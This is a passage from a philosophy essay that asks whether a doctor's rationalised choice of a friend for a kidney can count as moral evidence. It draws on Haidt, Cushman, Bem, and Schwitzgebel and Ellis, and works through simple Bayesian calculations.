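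An observer who has only the entry "Ben over Ana" can't look for any of these signs. With a year of entries and the patients' files, the observer could check whether disagreements cluster around the doctor's friends. To look for the remaining signs, the observer has to talk to the doctor, and the most informative question is probably about the colleague who gave a kidney to a friend. If the doctor says the colleague did nothing wrong, the doctor and the observer have a moral disagreement about friendship, which they can argue about openly. If the doctor condemns the colleague and can't explain how Ben's case was different, the observer has good reason to think the doctor was rationalising, even though Ben may still have had the stronger claim.

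## Can a rationalised judgement still be evidence?

Suppose the doctor condemns the colleague who gave a kidney to a friend but still defends choosing Ben, and the observer concludes that the doctor rationalised. The rationalisation might be a reason to think the doctor's verdict was false (a rebutting defeater), or it might only remove the support that the verdict gave to Ben's claim (an undercutting defeater).

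Learning that a judgement was rationalised normally only removes its support for the conclusion. A stranger whose confidence that Ben had the stronger claim rose from 0.5 to 0.67 because of the doctor's judgement should return to 0.5 on learning that the doctor would have favoured Ben either way. The stranger's confidence should not drop below 0.5, because a doctor who always sides with a friend also does so when the friend has the stronger claim.

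The genetic fallacy is inferring that a belief is false just because it has a bad cause. If a man bets on a horse because he likes its name, his bet is no reason to expect the horse to win or to lose. Similarly, Singer's argument from the causes of moral intuitions can at most show that they aren't evidence, which leaves open whether they are true.

A rationalised judgement can be evidence against its own conclusion if doctors with a friend on the list first read the files honestly, and rationalise only when the files seem to favour the other patient. Suppose an honest reading identifies the stronger claim 80% of the time, and the friend has the stronger claim in 50 of 100 cases. The doctors will misread the files and rationalise in 10 of those 50 cases, and will read them correctly and rationalise in 40 of the other 50. So when one of these doctors rationalises, the probability that the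 friend had the stronger claim is only 0.2. The evidence against the friend's claim is the doctor's honest reading, and the rationalisation matters only because it reveals that reading. An observer seldom knows that an honest reading took place, since a doctor who wanted Ben to have the kidney from the start may never have read Ana's file with an open mind.

### What is left after a biased search

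The doctor's reasons may be useful evidence even if the doctor's verdict is worthless as evidence. If the doctor says that Ben was getting worse, the observer can check Ben's test results. Whether the results support that claim does not depend on why the doctor looked for reasons.

However, the doctor's success in finding a reason to favour Ben gives the observer almost no evidence that Ben has the stronger claim. Suppose that ten factors bear on who should get the kidney, that each independently favours the patient with the stronger claim 60% of the time, and that the doctor searches for one that favours Ben. If Ben has the stronger claim, the doctor will find one 99.99% of the time (1 − 0.4¹⁰). If Ana has it, the doctor will still find one 99.4% of the time (1 − 0.6¹⁰). The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.006.

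If the observer instead checks all ten factors and finds that seven favour Ben and three favour Ana, the ratio is

(0.6/0.4)⁷ × (0.4/0.6)³ = 1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1,

which raises the probability from 0.5 to about 0.84. The doctor's reason is one of the seven and counts as much as the others. Someone just has to look for the reasons that the doctor had no wish to find.

A verdict can also be better than the reasons people give for it. In a blog post written with Schwitzgebel, Ellis (2016) considers whether our intuitive moral judgements are more trustworthy than our reasoning. If they are, a doctor's hunch could be good evidence even if every argument for it was bad, though not if the hunch came from friendship.

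### Do moral reasons usually come after the verdict?

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt thinks that we usually reach a moral verdict on an act through a quick intuitive reaction, and then reason mainly to justify that verdict, often to other people.

Haidt's best-known evidence comes from a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who decide to have sex once while travelling in Europe. They use two forms of birth control, enjoy it, tell nobody and feel closer afterwards. Most participants said that this was wrong. As Schwitzgebel and Ellis recount, a participant might first mention birth defects. When the interviewer points out the birth control, the participant might say that the siblings will damage their relationship, and then, after running out of reasons, that it is just wrong. Haidt calls this moral dumbfounding and attributes the verdict to disgust.

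If he is right, these verdicts are poor evidence, since people can be disgusted by harmless things. But critics question whether the participants had run out of reasons. In 2015 the psychologists Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman reported that many people did not believe the story's claim that the siblings' act was harmless. Someone can also condemn an act for the harm it risked. A drunk driver who gets home safely has hurt nobody, yet we can reasonably think the drive was wrong. An interviewer who insists that everyone was fine has not addressed this reason, even if the participant can't put it into words.

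Other experiments suggest that the reasons people give do matter to their verdicts. Audun Dahl and Talia Waltzer, who also worked on the study of students who had cheated, describe two in a commentary published with Cushman's *Rationalization is rational* (2020). When researchers interviewed people about pushing one person to his death to save five, 81% said it would be wrong, and nearly half of those people explained that the victim had nothing to do with the situation. In a second study, where the person who would be pushed had tried to kill the other five, only 27% said that pushing him was wrong. By contrast, Dahl and Waltzer report that making people feel disgusted by something irrelevant might move their rating of someone's conduct from 3 to 14 on a 100-point scale, but rarely changes their verdict from "okay" to "wrong".

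This does not refute Haidt's claim about timing. People might immediately feel that it is worse to kill someone uninvolved, and only later notice what they were reacting to. But if we want to use the verdict as evidence, whether it depended on the reason matters more than whether the reason came first. In this experiment, changing the fact people cited changed what most of them said. The equivalent test in the kidney case would be to change how ill Ben was and see whether the doctor still chose him.

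### Learning from what one has done

Cushman, a psychologist at Harvard, argues that finding reasons after acting can be a way of learning. He uses "rationalisation" more broadly than Schwitzgebel and Ellis do. For him, people rationalise when, after acting, they make up beliefs and desires that would have made the act rational, which they often then adopt. They need not be self-interested or otherwise biased.

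It is harder to explain why people would come to believe such a story than why they might tell it to others. In one experiment, researchers tricked participants into thinking that they had made an unconscious choice between two holiday destinations, such as Greece and Thailand. People who thought they had chosen Greece then liked it slightly more. This seems backwards, since people are supposed to choose things because they like them. The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their thoughts and actions conflict. They can no longer change the action, so they change the thoughts. Cushman accepts that this happens, but asks why evolution would have given us minds that work this way.

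Cushman's answer starts from the fact that much of what we do comes from instincts, habits and social norms rather than reasoning. Natural selection, experience and cultural evolution have shaped these, so they often lead us to do sensible things even though they are not based on beliefs and desires. For example, an infant who pulls back from a high edge may have no belief about heights. If the infant then explains the movement as reasoned, by supposing that heights are dangerous, the explanation is false about what caused the movement, but heights really are dangerous. Cushman therefore calls rationalisation a "useful fiction".

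The inference has the same form as those that economists and computer scientists use to work out other people's goals from their choices. If *a* is an action, *d* a set of desires and *b* a set of beliefs, then

P(d, b | a) ∝ P(a | d, b) × P(d, b),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". A set of beliefs and desires becomes more probable if it would have made the action likely, and if it was plausible to begin with. Suppose someone who knows nothing about snakes notices herself recoiling from one. The belief that snakes bite and the belief that they shoot crossbows would both explain this, but only one of them was at all plausible beforehand. If she had thought it 20% likely that snakes were dangerous, and would expect to recoil 90% of the time if they were and 10% if they were not, she should now think it about 69% likely.

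Cushman has to explain what she gains from this, since she was already avoiding the snake. He argues that beliefs are more flexible than instincts or habits. A mother who avoids a certain fish while pregnant only because it is the custom may still feed it to her baby, but she won't if she concludes that the fish is dangerous. People can also draw new aims from their habits. A tennis player who always rushes to the net after serving may explain that she wanted to attack while her opponent was off balance. She may never have had this aim before, but once she adopts it she can use it to plan other shots.

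The theory is relevant to the doctor because people can also keep a habit after forgetting the experiences that formed it. A doctor who has treated kidney patients for twenty years might reach for one file without knowing why. If the doctor then looks for a reason and notices a pattern in the test results that often comes before a sudden decline, the search has recovered something the doctor once learned. The doctor can then tell colleagues about the pattern and check whether other patients have it.

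This theory resembles one the psychologist Daryl Bem proposed in 1967. Bem argued that we can't directly observe what makes us act, so we infer our attitudes from our own behaviour, much as another person would. Someone might notice their furtive glances and flushed cheeks and conclude that they are in love. On Bem's theory, people change only their view of what they believe and want. Cushman objects that the beliefs and desires themselves change, and points out that people who have chosen an object are more likely to choose it again later.

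The two theories give the doctor's explanation a different status as evidence. Bem would expect the doctor to infer from the old log that "I must have thought that Ben was sicker", which is a guess about the doctor's past opinion. Cushman's theory allows the doctor to infer that "Ben was sicker", which is a claim about Ben. That claim could be true even if the doctor had no opinion about it at the time, as long as how sick Ben was somehow influenced the choice.

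### Objections and Cushman's reply

In a commentary on Cushman's article, Ellis and Schwitzgebel object that it leaves out the most typical cases of rationalisation. Dana, who kept the extra change, made up her excuses before she walked off with the money. She used them to give herself permission, not to recover information from a wise habit.

The philosopher Jason D'Cruz points out that people who believe their own excuses may be unable to pursue their own goals. He imagines a scientist whose colleagues warn her that her research is unsound. She decides they can't understand her originality, and may go on believing this even when her career is in danger. D'Cruz suggests distinguishing rationalisation that extracts information from rationalisation that starts from wishful thinking and distorts reality.

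Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argue that rationalising mainly protects our reputations. People are less likely to rationalise what they have done in private than in public. In one study, asking people to justify their decisions made participants in Hong Kong more likely to choose a compromise option and participants in the United States less likely to. Both changes matched what people in that culture would find easy to accept. If Altay and Mercier are right, a doctor who expects to face an ethics committee will tend to find whatever reasons the committee likes, which may have little to do with what the doctor noticed about Ben.

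Dahl and Waltzer think rationalisation is rare. In the holiday experiment, ratings shifted by less than a tenth of a point on a six-point scale. They also dispute one of Cushman's examples, a taboo in Fiji against eating certain seafood while pregnant or breastfeeding. Most of the seafood is toxic, and Cushman says most mothers avoid it simply because of the norm. According to Dahl and Waltzer, interviews with the mothers showed that most already believed it was risky.

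In reply, Cushman accepts that there are two kinds of rationalisation, which he calls self-serving and self-benefitting, using terms from another commentator, Tomer Ullman. People rationalise in a self-serving way to look good to themselves or others, and this generally makes their reasoning worse. Self-benefitting rationalisation draws on information in habits, instincts and norms, and generally makes reasoning better. Cushman leaves open whether one mental mechanism produces both. If it does, the doctor may be unable to tell by introspection which kind is taking place.

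He also argues that the effects were small because the researchers had assigned the holiday destinations at random. The participants' supposed choices therefore contained no information about which place they would enjoy, so a sensible person would learn little from them. This is a fair reply, but it explains only why these experiments might miss the benefits, and does not show that the benefits are common. Researchers could test for them by checking whether people who try to explain their past actions make better plans afterwards.

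There is some evidence that reasons found after a judgement can be good ones. Wim De Neys describes experiments with puzzles like this one. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much is the ball? Many people think of 10 cents, but the answer is 5. People who reason well often give the right answer immediately, yet struggle to justify it until they have had time to think. Their justification is still a proof, even though it comes after the answer, since 5 cents and $1.05 add up to $1.10. Moral verdicts are harder to check than sums, so we can't assume that the reasons we find for them later are as good.

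The most serious objection to treating rationalised judgements as evidence about morality is that instincts and norms evolved because they helped people to survive and reproduce, or helped customs to spread. Cushman agrees that "what is fit for nature may be unfit for ethics". A strong pull towards one's friends was probably useful to our ancestors. If the doctor works backwards from the choice of Ben to the principle that friends come first, the principle may describe that instinct perfectly, but this is not evidence that a hospital should put friends first when allocating kidneys.

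### When is the change an improvement?

The doctor's moral standards may change as well as the doctor's beliefs about Ben. Holton observes that people who find themselves doing something they would once have thought wrong can restore harmony by changing either what they do or what they judge. Changing the judgement is very common, though it may look illegitimate, and it often corrupts people. The psychologist Roy Baumeister gives many examples of people who took part in atrocities and came to think they were right to do so. But if sympathy first changes what someone does, as it did for Huck Finn, a change of judgement may bring their moral views closer to the truth. Holton says this can be the beginning of moral insight if it is "suitably constrained", but does not say what the constraint should be.

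Pressure to be consistent might help turn a rationalised judgement into evidence. Summers (2017), in *Post hoc ergo propter hoc*, argues that because people who rationalise are sincere, their reasons put them under pressure to act consistently in future, which helps them work out which reasons are good. In *Rationalizing our Way into Moral Progress* (2017), Summers argues that rationalisation can therefore contribute to moral progress. For example, a doctor who excuses choosing Ben by saying that the patient who is getting worse faster should come first may later have to apply this rule against a friend. If the doctor does so, the rule that began as an excuse now guides the doctor's decisions. Rehren and Blunden (2024), in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, warn that we have no idea whether moral reasoning causes moral progress. So even if this sometimes happens to individuals, it may explain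 little about how societies improve.

Consistency is not enough to distinguish improvement from corruption. After Dana excused herself for keeping extra change, she consistently excused Julio for doing the same. The doctor might similarly decide that doctors should favour patients they know well, because they can be surer that those patients will take their medicine. The doctor could apply this rule for years without contradiction, even though people with friends in the hospital would get most of the kidneys.

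The doctor needs support for the new rule that does not come from the choice it excuses, much as Daniels's independence constraint requires. The choice of Ben could support the rule if the doctor had been responding to whatever makes the rule a good one, but the doctor has to rule out other explanations first. Cushman predicts that someone who jumps away from a rubber snake will not conclude that rubber snakes are dangerous, because they can see that their instinct misfired. The doctor's friendship with Ben is a similar reason not to draw any conclusion from the choice. If the doctor had chosen between strangers, or had felt drawn to Ben's file before seeing the name on it, the choice would be better evidence.

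Suppose after the operation the doctor notices that Ben had been getting worse, and decides that patients declining faster should come first. There may be a good argument for this rule that has nothing to do with Ben, for instance that patients who decline quickly are more likely to die before another kidney becomes available. Other doctors can check whether this is true, and patients who would lose out under the rule can say whether it overlooks anything. If the rule survives these checks, the doctor should also apply it to the original decision, which means finding out how fast Ana was declining. If she was declining faster than Ben, the rule the doctor adopted to excuse the choice is a reason to think the choice was wrong.
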